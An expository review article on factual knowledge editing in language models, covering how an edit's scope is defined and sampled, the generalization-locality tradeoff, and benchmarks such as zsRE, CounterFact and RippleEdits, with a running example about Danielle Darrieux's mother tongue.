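# Edit Scope and the Tradeoff Between Generalization and Locality in Editing a Language Model's Facts

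## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Fact editing, also called knowledge editing or model editing, means changing a single fact in a trained language model's output without retraining the model. It is useful because facts go out of date, models learn errors from their training text, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is expensive. An editing method, usually called an editor, takes a short statement of the new fact and changes the model, or something attached to it, so that the model gives the new answer.

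Making a model give the new answer is fairly easy, but controlling which inputs the edit affects is harder. After an edit to the name of a country's head of government, the model should give the new name however the question is worded, and its answers for every other country should stay the same. The edit scope is the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit.

### Next words and fact triples

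A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A program produces text by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again. The probabilities sum to one, so an edit that makes one continuation more likely has to make others less likely.

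A language model contains no list of facts that someone could open and correct, so researchers infer what it has stored from the continuations it ranks as most likely. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after which GPT reliably predicts "Seattle". A fact can count as known even if the model gives the right answer a fairly modest probability. That probability averaged 27.0 percent across a sample of 1,000 facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL completed correctly.

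Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). Meng and colleagues give the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer) on their project page. A triple has no fixed wording, so to test a model for the fact, researchers put the subject into a sentence template for the relation and check whether the model continues with the object.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) defines an edit request as a prompt and the sequence of tokens that should now follow it, which together usually make one sentence. The request includes no rewordings and no examples of what should stay the same, so the editor has to get the scope from somewhere else.

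### The running example

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 edit requests that much of the later research uses. An appendix to *CollabEdit* (2024) reprints the test set's first record. The subject is Danielle Darrieux, a French actress and singer, and the original triple is (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). The edit is meant to make the model complete the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

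In a counterfactual edit, the new fact is deliberately false, so a success is unlikely to reflect prior knowledge. An older test set, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), uses true answers instead. For example, one of its edits sets the commissioning year of the Panzer 58, a tank, to 1958, which is correct. A model may already give the right answer, in which case the editor gets credit for doing nothing. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the requested zsRE answer 22.2 percent of the time before any edit. For a newer model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Jeong and colleagues report 26.00 percent on zsRE, compared with 0.87 percent on CounterFact, where the requested answers are false.

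This has a drawback. A real correction usually fits with the other things a model has learned, but an edit that makes Darrieux an English speaker fits poorly with her French birthplace and nationality. It isn't obvious how much else should change to match.

Five queries about this edit will come up again in later sections:

| Query | Prompt | Right answer before the edit | Right answer after the edit |
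|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native" | French | English |
| Another person | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | French | French |
| Another fact about Darrieux | "Danielle Darrieux was born in" | Bordeaux | Bordeaux |
| Negation | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" | anything but French | anything but English |
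| Consequence | "The country where Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue originated is" | France | England |

The first three prompts come from the CounterFact record. The sentence about Shayna is part of the paraphrase because CounterFact puts unrelated text before the reworded statement. Montesquieu is a nearby subject, meaning a different subject that had the same relation and object as Darrieux before the edit. Each CounterFact record includes ten prompts about nearby subjects.

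The birthplace row is somewhat ambiguous. literarybibliography.eu's entry *Danielle Darrieux* gives Bordeaux, and a native speaker of English can be born there. But CounterFact uses this prompt to generate free text, which it compares with Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is true, in this case native speakers of English. A continuation about London would probably score better than one about Bordeaux.

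In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added the negated prompt, which has no single right answer, though "English" is wrong after the edit. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of nine editors, and the edited models still produced the new object on 67 to 77 percent of the negated prompts.

The last query follows the pattern of the multi-hop questions discussed in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Such a question links the edited fact to a second fact that the model already has, which here is the country where English originated. The edit request contains neither the second fact nor the final answer.

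### Reliability, generalization and locality

Most papers score an editor on three requirements, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out in a common form in *Editing Large Language Models*. Reliability, or efficacy, is whether the edited model gives the new answer to the edit prompt. Generalization is whether it gives the right new answer to other inputs inside the scope. In practice, tests of generalization mostly use the equivalence neighbourhood, the inputs that ask for the edited fact in other words. Yao and colleagues objected that such paraphrases often change only a few words, and proposed a separate score, portability, for questions that require the new fact as a step towards a different answer.

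Locality, or specificity, is whether the edited model behaves as it did before on inputs outside the scope, even where the old behaviour was wrong. If the unedited model wrongly gave Latin as Montesquieu's native language, an edit about Darrieux should not change that answer.

Generalization and locality are each trivial to achieve without the other. An unedited model has perfect locality, and a model that answers "English" for everyone's mother tongue has perfect reliability and passes every paraphrase test about Darrieux. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compares generalization and locality to recall and precision in classification, where a classifier can always improve one by giving up the other. Meng and colleagues treat having both as the mark of knowing a fact rather than parroting a sentence. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower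 to Rome, the model should direct someone who asks how to visit the tower to Rome, but it should not change the locations of other tourist attractions.

An edit can change a model's probabilities substantially without changing its top answer. "French" might remain the most likely continuation for Montesquieu while its probability falls from 90 to 40 percent. Some researchers therefore also report KL divergence, which measures how much the edited model's next-word probabilities differ from the unedited model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

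### The families of editors

The simplest approach is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the edit sentence until the new answer is likely, often with most of the weights frozen. KLOD, for instance, changes one matrix in one layer. In its main configuration, it stops raising the new answer's probability once each of the answer's tokens reaches 85 percent.

Trained editors use a second network, called a hypernetwork, which learns from many example edits to predict the weight change for a new request. The best-known, MEND, transforms the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted update.

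Locate-then-edit methods compute a direct change to chosen weight matrices. To choose where to edit, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name inside the model so that the model no longer produced the fact, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the fact back. The states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name ("Darrieux" in the running example). Their editor, ROME, writes the new association into a matrix at that point. MEMIT extends the approach to thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit is a later variant.

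External memories leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits elsewhere. SERAC uses a component called a scope gate to determine whether an edit applies to each input, and sends matching inputs to a separate model. The memory can also be text in the prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that makes the Darrieux edit this way, with worked examples followed by the new fact. Some examples pair a new fact with a prompt it should not affect, such as a fact about Ewa Farna's mother tongue followed by a prompt about Bernard Czapliński.

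Liu and colleagues do not count the last family as editing. They class systems that look facts up in an external store as retrieval and leave them out of their tests. The division into four families is still common, and *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) uses it.

After the same edit, a model's answer about Danielle Darrieux's birthplace can depend on the editor used. *SWEA* (2024) shows how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, continued "Danielle Darrieux was born in" after the French-to-English edit. With MEMIT it gave London, and with PMET, a relative of MEMIT, it gave the United Kingdom. With fine-tuning it repeated the word "English", and with ROME it produced a string of broken characters. With GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added store, it gave France. These are single samples, so they provide little evidence of how often each result occurs.

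### The reported tradeoff

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 and presented the conflict between generalization and locality as a weakness of earlier editors. They reported that, on CounterFact, other methods sacrificed one or the other, while ROME kept both. If that had settled the matter, later work should have focused on computational efficiency and scale.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report a conflict between generalization and locality. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* plots one against the other for a range of editors and describes a tradeoff. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) finds that edited models can recall a new fact perfectly in the declarative wording of the edit but fail when the same fact comes up in a question or an instruction. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a theorem that no weight edit can fully achieve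 both generalization and locality, assuming that models store facts in superposition, with more features than a layer has dimensions. Ye and colleagues call generalization "far from satisfactory" after years of work. They were surprised to find, however, that classic editors applied to recent models often generalized well when the models were asked complex questions in an ordinary chat.

The clearest numbers come from Jeong and colleagues, who made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and compared KLOD with LocFT-BF, an earlier fine-tuning method. LocFT-BF scored 55.83 percent on generalization and 1.87 percent on locality. KLOD raised locality to 44.75 percent but lowered generalization to 47.37 percent. They call this a tradeoff, and a user can adjust the balance by changing the probability at which KLOD stops.

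These findings do not flatly contradict the 2022 result, because the conditions differ so much. Meng and colleagues edited one fact at a time, in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and said that ROME was not meant for large-scale use. In the 3,000-edit test on Llama3, ROME finished with a locality of 1.00 percent and little reliability. The tradeoff also does not appear in every setting. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD beat the older LocFT-BF on both generalization (68.10 percent against 55.20) and locality (29.45 percent against 8.13).

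## How the scope of an edit is defined and sampled

Scores for generalization and locality depend on which inputs a researcher counts as inside the edit scope. Most later work uses definitions from three papers published in 2021 and 2022. Across these papers, the definition of the scope widened from rewordings of one question to every input whose answer the new fact changes. The most widely used test sets still check only a handful of inputs per edit, and the choice of those inputs strongly affects the results.

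### From equivalent inputs to affected answers

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes an edit by an input $x$, the answer $y$ that the model currently gives, and the answer $a$ that it should give. One of the paper's examples is the question "What is the capital of Namibia?", which the model answered with "Namibia" before the edit and "Windhoek" after it. If $f(x; \theta)$ is the answer a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $x$, the task is to find new weights $\theta'$ such that $f(x; \theta') = a$ and every other prediction stays the same.

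Taken literally, this would forbid any change to the answer when someone rewords the question. De Cao and colleagues therefore allow an optional set $\mathcal{P}^x$ of inputs that mean the same as $x$ and should change along with it. Nobody can check every other prediction, so they use a finite set $\mathcal{O}^x$ of other inputs from the dataset instead. Their editor, a hypernetwork with weights $\phi$, trains on both sets:

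$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{P}^x} \mathcal{L}(\theta'; \hat{x}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{C}(\theta, \theta', f; \mathcal{O}^x) \le m$$

The objective is generalization, measured by the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is low when the edited model gives the new answer. The constraint $\mathcal{C}$ enforces locality. It sums the KL divergences between the original and edited models on the other inputs, and this total can be at most $m$.

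Locality in this sense concerns the model's answers, not its weights. De Cao and colleagues' edited fact-checking model kept 98.14 percent of its other predictions with the KL constraint, but only 45.10 percent when they replaced that constraint with a penalty on how far the weights moved.

De Cao and colleagues generated rewordings by translating each input into German and back, which gave 25 candidates. They discarded any candidate that the unedited model answered differently from the original, so the set excludes wordings on which the model was already inconsistent. On question answering, the editor scored 92.06 percent on rewordings written by people and 86.50 percent on the translated ones. De Cao and colleagues suspect that some translations changed the meaning or were not fluent. If the meaning changed, an answer counted as a failure may be correct for the reworded question.

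*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MEND, gave the set of rewordings its usual name, the equivalence neighbourhood, and the notation $N(x_e, y_e)$, where $x_e$ is the edit input and $y_e$ the new answer. In the paper's example, an edit changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, and the neighbourhood includes "Who is the UK PM?" with the answer Boris Johnson. Because $N$ is a set of pairs $(x'_e, y'_e)$, it could include inputs whose right answer differs from $y_e$, but in the paper's datasets the right answer is always $y_e$.

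What counts as an equivalent input also depends on the data. For questions and factual claims, the MEND paper generates equivalent inputs by back-translation. For passages of Wikipedia text, it cuts up to half of the tokens from the beginning, and the edited model should still produce the same continuation.

The locality input, $x_{loc}$, is a random draw from the dataset, such as "What team does Messi play for?". Mitchell and colleagues draw it independently of the edit and reason that it is very likely to be unrelated. In one of their own examples, after an edit to the president of Mexico, the model also named the new president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, as the vice-president. A random question would almost never catch this change, because it would have to ask about the vice-president of Mexico. A test that only counts correct answers would also miss it, because the model's answer before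 the edit, "Yadier Benjamin Ramos", was wrong too.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SERAC, defines the scope $S(z_e)$ of an edit $z_e$ as the set of inputs whose true label (the correct answer) the edit affects. The same group had previously relied on equivalence. For the UK edit, the scope includes "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM", although neither question rewords the edit prompt or has "Boris Johnson" as its answer.

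This makes it possible to write down the ideal edited model. Let $t(x)$ be the correct answer to $x$ before the edit and $t_e(x)$ the correct answer with the new fact in place. (For a prompt with many right answers, such as the negated one in the running example, each is a set of acceptable answers.) Then

$$S(z_e) = \{x : t_e(x) \neq t(x)\}$$

and, if $f$ is the unedited model, the ideal edited model $f^*$ is

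$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} t_e(x) & \text{if } x \in S(z_e) \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S(z_e) \end{cases}$$

An edited model must answer correctly within the edit's scope and behave as it did before everywhere else. Some editors that store edits outside the weights implement this rule directly. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), for example, presents an editor whose output is bit-for-bit identical to the original model's whenever no stored edit applies.

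For several edits made together, the SERAC paper takes the scope to be the union of the separate scopes. This isn't quite right when edits interact. Suppose one edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English and another does the same for Montesquieu. The question of whether they share a mother tongue is in the scope of each edit, because either edit alone changes the answer from yes to no. With both edits, the answer is yes, as it was originally, so the question is outside the scope of the combined edits even though it is in the union.

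### Hard examples on both sides of the boundary

Mitchell and colleagues also distinguish easy inputs from hard ones. An in-scope input is hard if its new answer takes some reasoning to work out from the edit, and an out-of-scope input is hard if it closely resembles the edit but should keep its old answer.

The test set QA-hard includes hard inputs both inside and outside an edit's scope. One edit changes the answer to "What type of submarine was USS Lawrence (DD-8) classified as?" to "Gearing-class destroyer". (The question appears this way in the data, although the ship was a destroyer.) The hard in-scope input is a true-or-false question about whether the ship was a Paulding-class destroyer, and the answer is now false. The hard out-of-scope input asks the original question about a different ship, the USS Sumner. The sampling procedure for hard out-of-scope inputs used a separate model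 to represent each question as a vector, and favoured questions whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit's.

Hard inputs lower scores for both generalization and locality. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a clean comparison because it trains only on the edit itself, not on the sampled inputs. With ten edits at a time on T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, the fine-tuned model answered 57.2 percent of in-scope inputs correctly in the easier QA test and 32.1 percent in QA-hard. The share of out-of-scope answers that changed rose from 5.4 to 10.9 percent. Both tests use the same editing data, so the difference comes from the sampled inputs.

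The labels for hard examples are not always reliable. Another SERAC test set uses factual claims about changing events. One edit states that only seven of the 16 teams in the AFC, one of the NFL's two conferences, reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The matching hard out-of-scope claim is that fewer than half of the teams reached it between 1995 and 2017. Any team counted in the shorter period is also counted in the longer one, so if the edit is true, the claim must be too. If the unedited model had rejected the claim, an edited model that correctly accepted it would lose points for locality.

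### When the true label is unclear

The SERAC definition works best when an edit reflects a real change in the world. When Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as prime minister, the correct answers before and after were on public record, including answers to questions that no dataset builder had thought of.

Scope is harder to define when an edit corrects a model's mistake. Windhoek was the capital of Namibia both before and after De Cao and colleagues edited their model, so the edit affects no true label and its scope is empty under the literal definition. A reasonable fix is to include every input that the model gets wrong because of the mistake, but this requires knowing why the model gave each wrong answer. Suppose the model also gives the wrong city for Namibia's parliament. The edit should correct this answer if the error follows from the mistake about the capital, but locality requires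 the answer to stay wrong if the error is a separate gap in the model's knowledge.

Counterfactual edits, which make up all of CounterFact, are harder still, because the answers can't be checked against reality. Someone has to decide what else would be true if the false claim were true. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect this to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information. They argue that model editing inherits the unsolved problems of that field.

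The scope of an edit is hard to define partly because new information often fits several possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it often isn't clear which world that is. The Darrieux edit has the same problem. She could have grown up in Bordeaux with English-speaking parents, or she could have been born in England and moved to France for her career. Her birthplace is within the edit's scope only in the second case.

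An edit request also has no context. Hase and colleagues give the example of an edit that places the Space Needle in London, with no source and no surrounding conversation. The same edit sentence could mean that the tower was moved there last year or that it has always stood there, and only the second reading changes the answers about where it was built.

The right conclusion can also depend on what the model believed beforehand, since two rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The scope would then depend on both the edit and the model, but test sets use one answer key for every model. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing research that considered a model's background beliefs when judging its behaviour after an edit.

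Scope is also hard to define when a relation allows more than one object, as many do. CounterFact labels Tom Hanks's profession only as "actor", but Hase and colleagues found that a Google search lists 13 professions for him. If an edit makes Hanks a chemist, the answer to "Is Tom Hanks an actor?" changes only if he has stopped acting, which the edit doesn't specify. The mother tongue relation has a milder version of this problem, because a child can grow up with two languages.

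Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right answers are known. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added their own rules about how some properties depend on others, such as a rule that a person's place of birth makes a certain citizenship likely. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and used a Bayesian model to calculate how probable each statement should be after an edit. This gives every test query a well-defined target probability, but only for a model trained solely on the artificial world.

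It also treats scope as a matter of degree rather than as a set $S(z_e)$ with a sharp boundary. An edit should change the probabilities of connected facts by different amounts, many of them small. By this standard, the Darrieux edit should make a birth in Bordeaux less probable without ruling it out.

### What counts as unrelated

Locality is also loosely defined. The MEND paper requires no change on "unrelated" inputs but gives no test for whether an input is related. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) puts the edit input and its equivalence neighbourhood in scope, and still defines out-of-scope inputs as those unrelated to the edit.

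Some prompts are neither clearly in scope nor clearly out of scope under the 2026 definition. "The native language of Montesquieu is" does not reword the Darrieux prompt, but it asks for the same property and has the answer the Darrieux prompt had before the edit. "Danielle Darrieux was born in" is about the same person. The SERAC definition depends only on whether the correct answer changes, so it puts the Montesquieu prompt out of scope. Similarity to the edit affects only how hard the input is.

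Most of the hard out-of-scope inputs fall in this gap, so a researcher who takes "unrelated" literally and samples at random will rarely test any of them.

The SERAC paper accepts that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous". It relies on two sampling functions that come with each dataset instead of a rule. The function $I(z_e)$ returns an in-scope input with its new answer, and $O(z_e)$ returns an out-of-scope input. In a test, the scope is therefore whatever the dataset builder chose to sample, and an editor trained on such samples learns the same choices.

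### How zsRE samples the scope

Levy and colleagues published zsRE, a collection of questions about facts, in 2017 for research on extracting relations from text. De Cao and colleagues turned it into an editing test because people had written alternative wordings for about 30 percent of the questions.

Papers that use zsRE differ in how they choose the new answers. De Cao and colleagues took them from a model's own lower-ranked guesses, which are plausible but not necessarily true, and the MEND paper used a similar method. Meng and colleagues used the true answers. The zsRE results in one paper can therefore come mostly from inserting false answers, while those in another come from teaching the model correct facts.

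Meng and colleagues tested editors on 10,000 records from a version of the dataset in which each record has an edit, one paraphrase and one unrelated question. For the Panzer 58 edit, the edit prompt is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the paraphrase asks for the date of the tank's launch, which is not quite the same thing. The locality question, drawn at random from the dataset, asks when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended. If the edit had also changed the commissioning year of every other tank to 1958, this record would not show it.

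Meng and colleagues concluded that the random question is not a sensitive measure of damage. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of the random questions correctly. After edits by each of seven editors or versions of editors, it answered between 23.2 and 24.9 percent correctly. They argued that unwanted changes are most likely for neighbouring subjects, and that a question drawn at random from so many facts is rarely about one of them.

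### How CounterFact samples the scope

CounterFact was their response. Each record starts from a true triple $(s, r, o^c)$ in ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with handwritten sentence templates for each relation. Meng and colleagues then built the record in four steps:

1. They drew a false object $o^*$ from other ParaRel facts with the same relation. This keeps the false answer plausible in kind, so a language replaces a language.
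2. They picked one template for the relation and inserted the subject to make the edit prompt.
3. They picked two other templates to make the paraphrases.
4. They searched Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and the same true object, put those subjects into the templates, and sampled ten of the resulting prompts.

For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the last step might return the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. The 21,919 records average 645 per relation, so they cover about 34 relations. The full set has 82,650 prompts about nearby subjects, far fewer than ten times the number of records, presumably because the total counts distinct prompts and many records share neighbours.

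Tests use nearby subjects because the model represents them with similar internal vectors, so a change aimed at one is more likely to affect the others. They are also easy to score, since their correct answer is the old object and the test can check whether the edited model still gives it a higher probability than the new one.

The results for GPT-2 XL show how much this choice matters. All the figures are percentages from Meng and colleagues:

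| Editor | Locality on zsRE (random question) | Locality on CounterFact (nearby subjects) | Generalization on CounterFact (paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 78.1 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 40.4 | 87.9 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 23.4 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 | 65.4 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 | 96.4 |

The two locality columns are not on the same scale, and the edits differ too. The zsRE score requires the model's top answer to be correct, while the CounterFact score only requires the old object to be more probable than the new one. Still, the two versions of fine-tuning differ in locality by only 0.2 points on zsRE but by about 30 points on CounterFact, where the version with better locality is about 39 points worse on paraphrases. Measuring locality only with random questions would have shown almost no tradeoff between them.

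CounterFact's sample is still narrow. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reprints the whole Darrieux record, whose ten prompts about nearby subjects cover only eight people because the politician François Bayrou appears three times. Most of the eight are politicians and none is an actor. In another record, which moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, none of the nearby subjects is a university. A nearby subject needs to share only one property with the edited subject, so a closer match, such as another French film actress of the same period, may well be a harder test.

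The ten prompts also leave out people whose mother tongue is neither French nor English, so the nearby-subject score would not change if the edit caused the model to give English as the mother tongue of native German speakers. The record does list some native English speakers, including J. R. R. Tolkien and Douglas Adams, but "English" is the right answer for them whether or not the edit has affected other people.

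Some of the paraphrases only loosely match the edited statement. One of the two ends with "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". Even if her mother tongue were English, Darrieux would have spoken French too, because she spent her career in French cinema. "French" could therefore still be a correct continuation, but the scoring counts it as a failure to generalize.

Even within the set of nearby subjects, the surrounding text makes a difference. For their test set CounterFact+, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edit statement in front of each prompt about a nearby subject. The model therefore reads that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before it has to complete the sentence about Montesquieu. The right answer is still French. These are the shares of prompts on which GPT-J gave the old object a higher probability than the new one:

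| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Some of the drop has nothing to do with editing, since the unedited model also loses 20 points. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that this is because language models tend to favour words that have just appeared in their input. But ROME falls from 4 to 30 points below the unedited model, and MEMIT from 1 to 23. MEMIT has the best locality of the three editors on CounterFact, but fine-tuning has the best on CounterFact+.

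A test set contains a sample of edits as well as a sample of inputs. Meng and colleagues made CounterFact's edits harder by choosing false objects to which the model assigned low probability, because earlier tests had often included only changes that were already plausible under the model. But these edits may still be easier than real corrections, since Hase and colleagues point to earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. Results on CounterFact may therefore be a poor guide to how well an editor would fix real errors.

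### Sorting inputs by subject and relation

To show what these test sets cover, the table below sorts inputs for the Darrieux edit by whether they share the edit's subject and whether they share its relation. The inputs are the five queries from the running example and those that each test set provides.

| | Same relation (mother tongue) | Different relation |
|---|---|---|
| **Same subject (Darrieux)** | Running example: paraphrase, negation. zsRE: one paraphrase. CounterFact: two paraphrases. | Running example: birthplace, consequence. zsRE: **empty**. CounterFact: **empty**, apart from free-text prompts that do not test locality. |
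| **Different subject** | Running example: Montesquieu. zsRE: **empty**. CounterFact: ten prompts about nearby subjects. | Running example: none. zsRE: one random question. CounterFact: **empty**. |

A random zsRE question could belong in any cell, but it will almost always have a different subject and relation from the edited fact. Neither test set includes negated prompts, so they cover only part of the top-left cell.

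Context also matters in the bottom-right cell, where tests on zsRE showed very little damage. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

Neither test set has examples in the top-right cell, and this is the more serious omission. A model may store dozens of facts about a well-known person, and editing one could disturb the rest. MEND's mistake about the vice-president of Mexico belongs in this cell.

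The table does not define the scope, because its top-right cell contains both the consequence query, whose answer should change, and the birthplace query, whose answer probably should not. The bottom row can also contain in-scope inputs. For example, the edit about the UK changes the answer to "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", even though the subject of that question is Johnson.

Defining the scope also requires deciding what counts as the same subject. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes an example from RippleEdits, a 2023 test set, in which an edit changes the sibling of the musician Prince. The model should also give the new answer to questions that use "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records" instead of "Prince", so the subject in the table has to be the person rather than the name.

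For the top-right cell, RippleEdits also tests whether unrelated facts about the edited subject stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) covers both the facts in this cell that should change and those that should not. If an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the first lady should change too, but the capital, currency, language and continent should not. Relations in the second group must be logically independent of the edited one.

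This rule works well for the United States, since nobody would infer the country's currency from the name of its president. It works less well for Darrieux. Her birthplace is logically independent of her mother tongue, so by this rule it should not change. But a person's birthplace is good evidence of their native language, so by the Bayesian standard of Hase and colleagues, the probability of Bordeaux should fall. Anyone building a test set that fills this cell has to choose between the two standards for each relation they include.

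## Whether the consequences of a fact belong to its scope

The consequence query in the running example is about the country where Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue originated. If her mother tongue were English, the right answer would change from "France" to "England". Researchers disagree about whether an editor is responsible for this change. On the narrow view, an edit's scope contains the edit prompt and its paraphrases, and everything else should stay the same. On the wide view, the scope also includes whatever follows from the new fact.

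Yao and colleagues gave a precise version of the narrow view in 2023, in which every in-scope input has the same new answer, here "English". The consequence query has a different answer, "England", so it can't be in scope. It doesn't fit outside the scope either, because Yao and colleagues describe out-of-scope inputs as unrelated to the edit. Under the stricter rule that De Cao and colleagues started from, every other prediction stays the same, so the answer to the consequence query should remain "France".

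The SERAC definition of scope takes the wide view, and *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) turned that view into a detailed test. The paper treats a model's knowledge as a graph of fact triples. The ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ of an edit $\delta$ is the set of triples that the model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of this set, called the edit's severity, varies a lot. Moving Rome from Italy to France also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome, while giving the musician Prince another sibling changes much less.

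### One query with two scores

Suppose two editors each make the Darrieux edit, producing models A and B, and we test both models on three queries from the running example: the paraphrase, the one about Montesquieu and the consequence. Both models answer "English" to the paraphrase and "French" for Montesquieu. On the consequence query, model A answers "England" and model B answers "France".

| | Model A ("England") | Model B ("France") |
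|---|---|---|
| Generalization, narrow view | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Locality, narrow view | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Generalization, wide view | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Locality, wide view | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

"England" counts as a generalization success on the wide view and a locality failure on the narrow one. Model A gets a perfect score on the wide view and model B gets one on the narrow view, so neither view creates a tradeoff by itself. The tradeoff appears if a researcher measures generalization on the wide view and locality on the narrow view, because then no model can get full marks on both, however good the editor is.

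This disagreement can explain only part of the reported tradeoff. CounterFact measures locality with questions about nearby subjects, such as Montesquieu. The answers should stay the same under both definitions, so low scores there reflect real damage. The definitions differ mainly on queries that depend on the edited fact without rewording it.

### Test sets that include consequences

Cohen and colleagues' test set, RippleEdits, has six categories of query. The examples below are for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

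| Category | Example query | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling | Now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
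| Preservation | A sibling of Prince other than Carminowe | None: Tyka Nelson is still correct |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | None |

Cohen and colleagues decided by hand which facts an edit should change. For each of 54 relations, they listed the relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. The list for "mother", for example, includes siblings, aunts and uncles. Other facts about the subject that use one of the 54 relations should keep their old answers. The queries stay within two steps of the edited subject or object in the graph. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

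They tested 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with an average of 19 to 27 queries per edit. They scored only edits that had worked on the edit prompt, and only queries the model had answered correctly beforehand. ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model and the group of facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" was much simpler and did better, beating ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

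Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two kinds of compositionality. Cohen and colleagues' averages for GPT-2 suggest that it depends on the editor:

| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
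|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The last column measures locality, and its scores are about as bad as the rest. The editing methods failed to update the consequences of an edit and also damaged facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. Under a pure tradeoff, edits that failed to spread to their consequences would at least have left other facts unchanged.

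The errors fit this reading. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 queries that ROME-edited models got wrong. The models had kept their original answer in only 20.5 to 27 percent of cases. In the rest, they gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or replied with something like "unknown".

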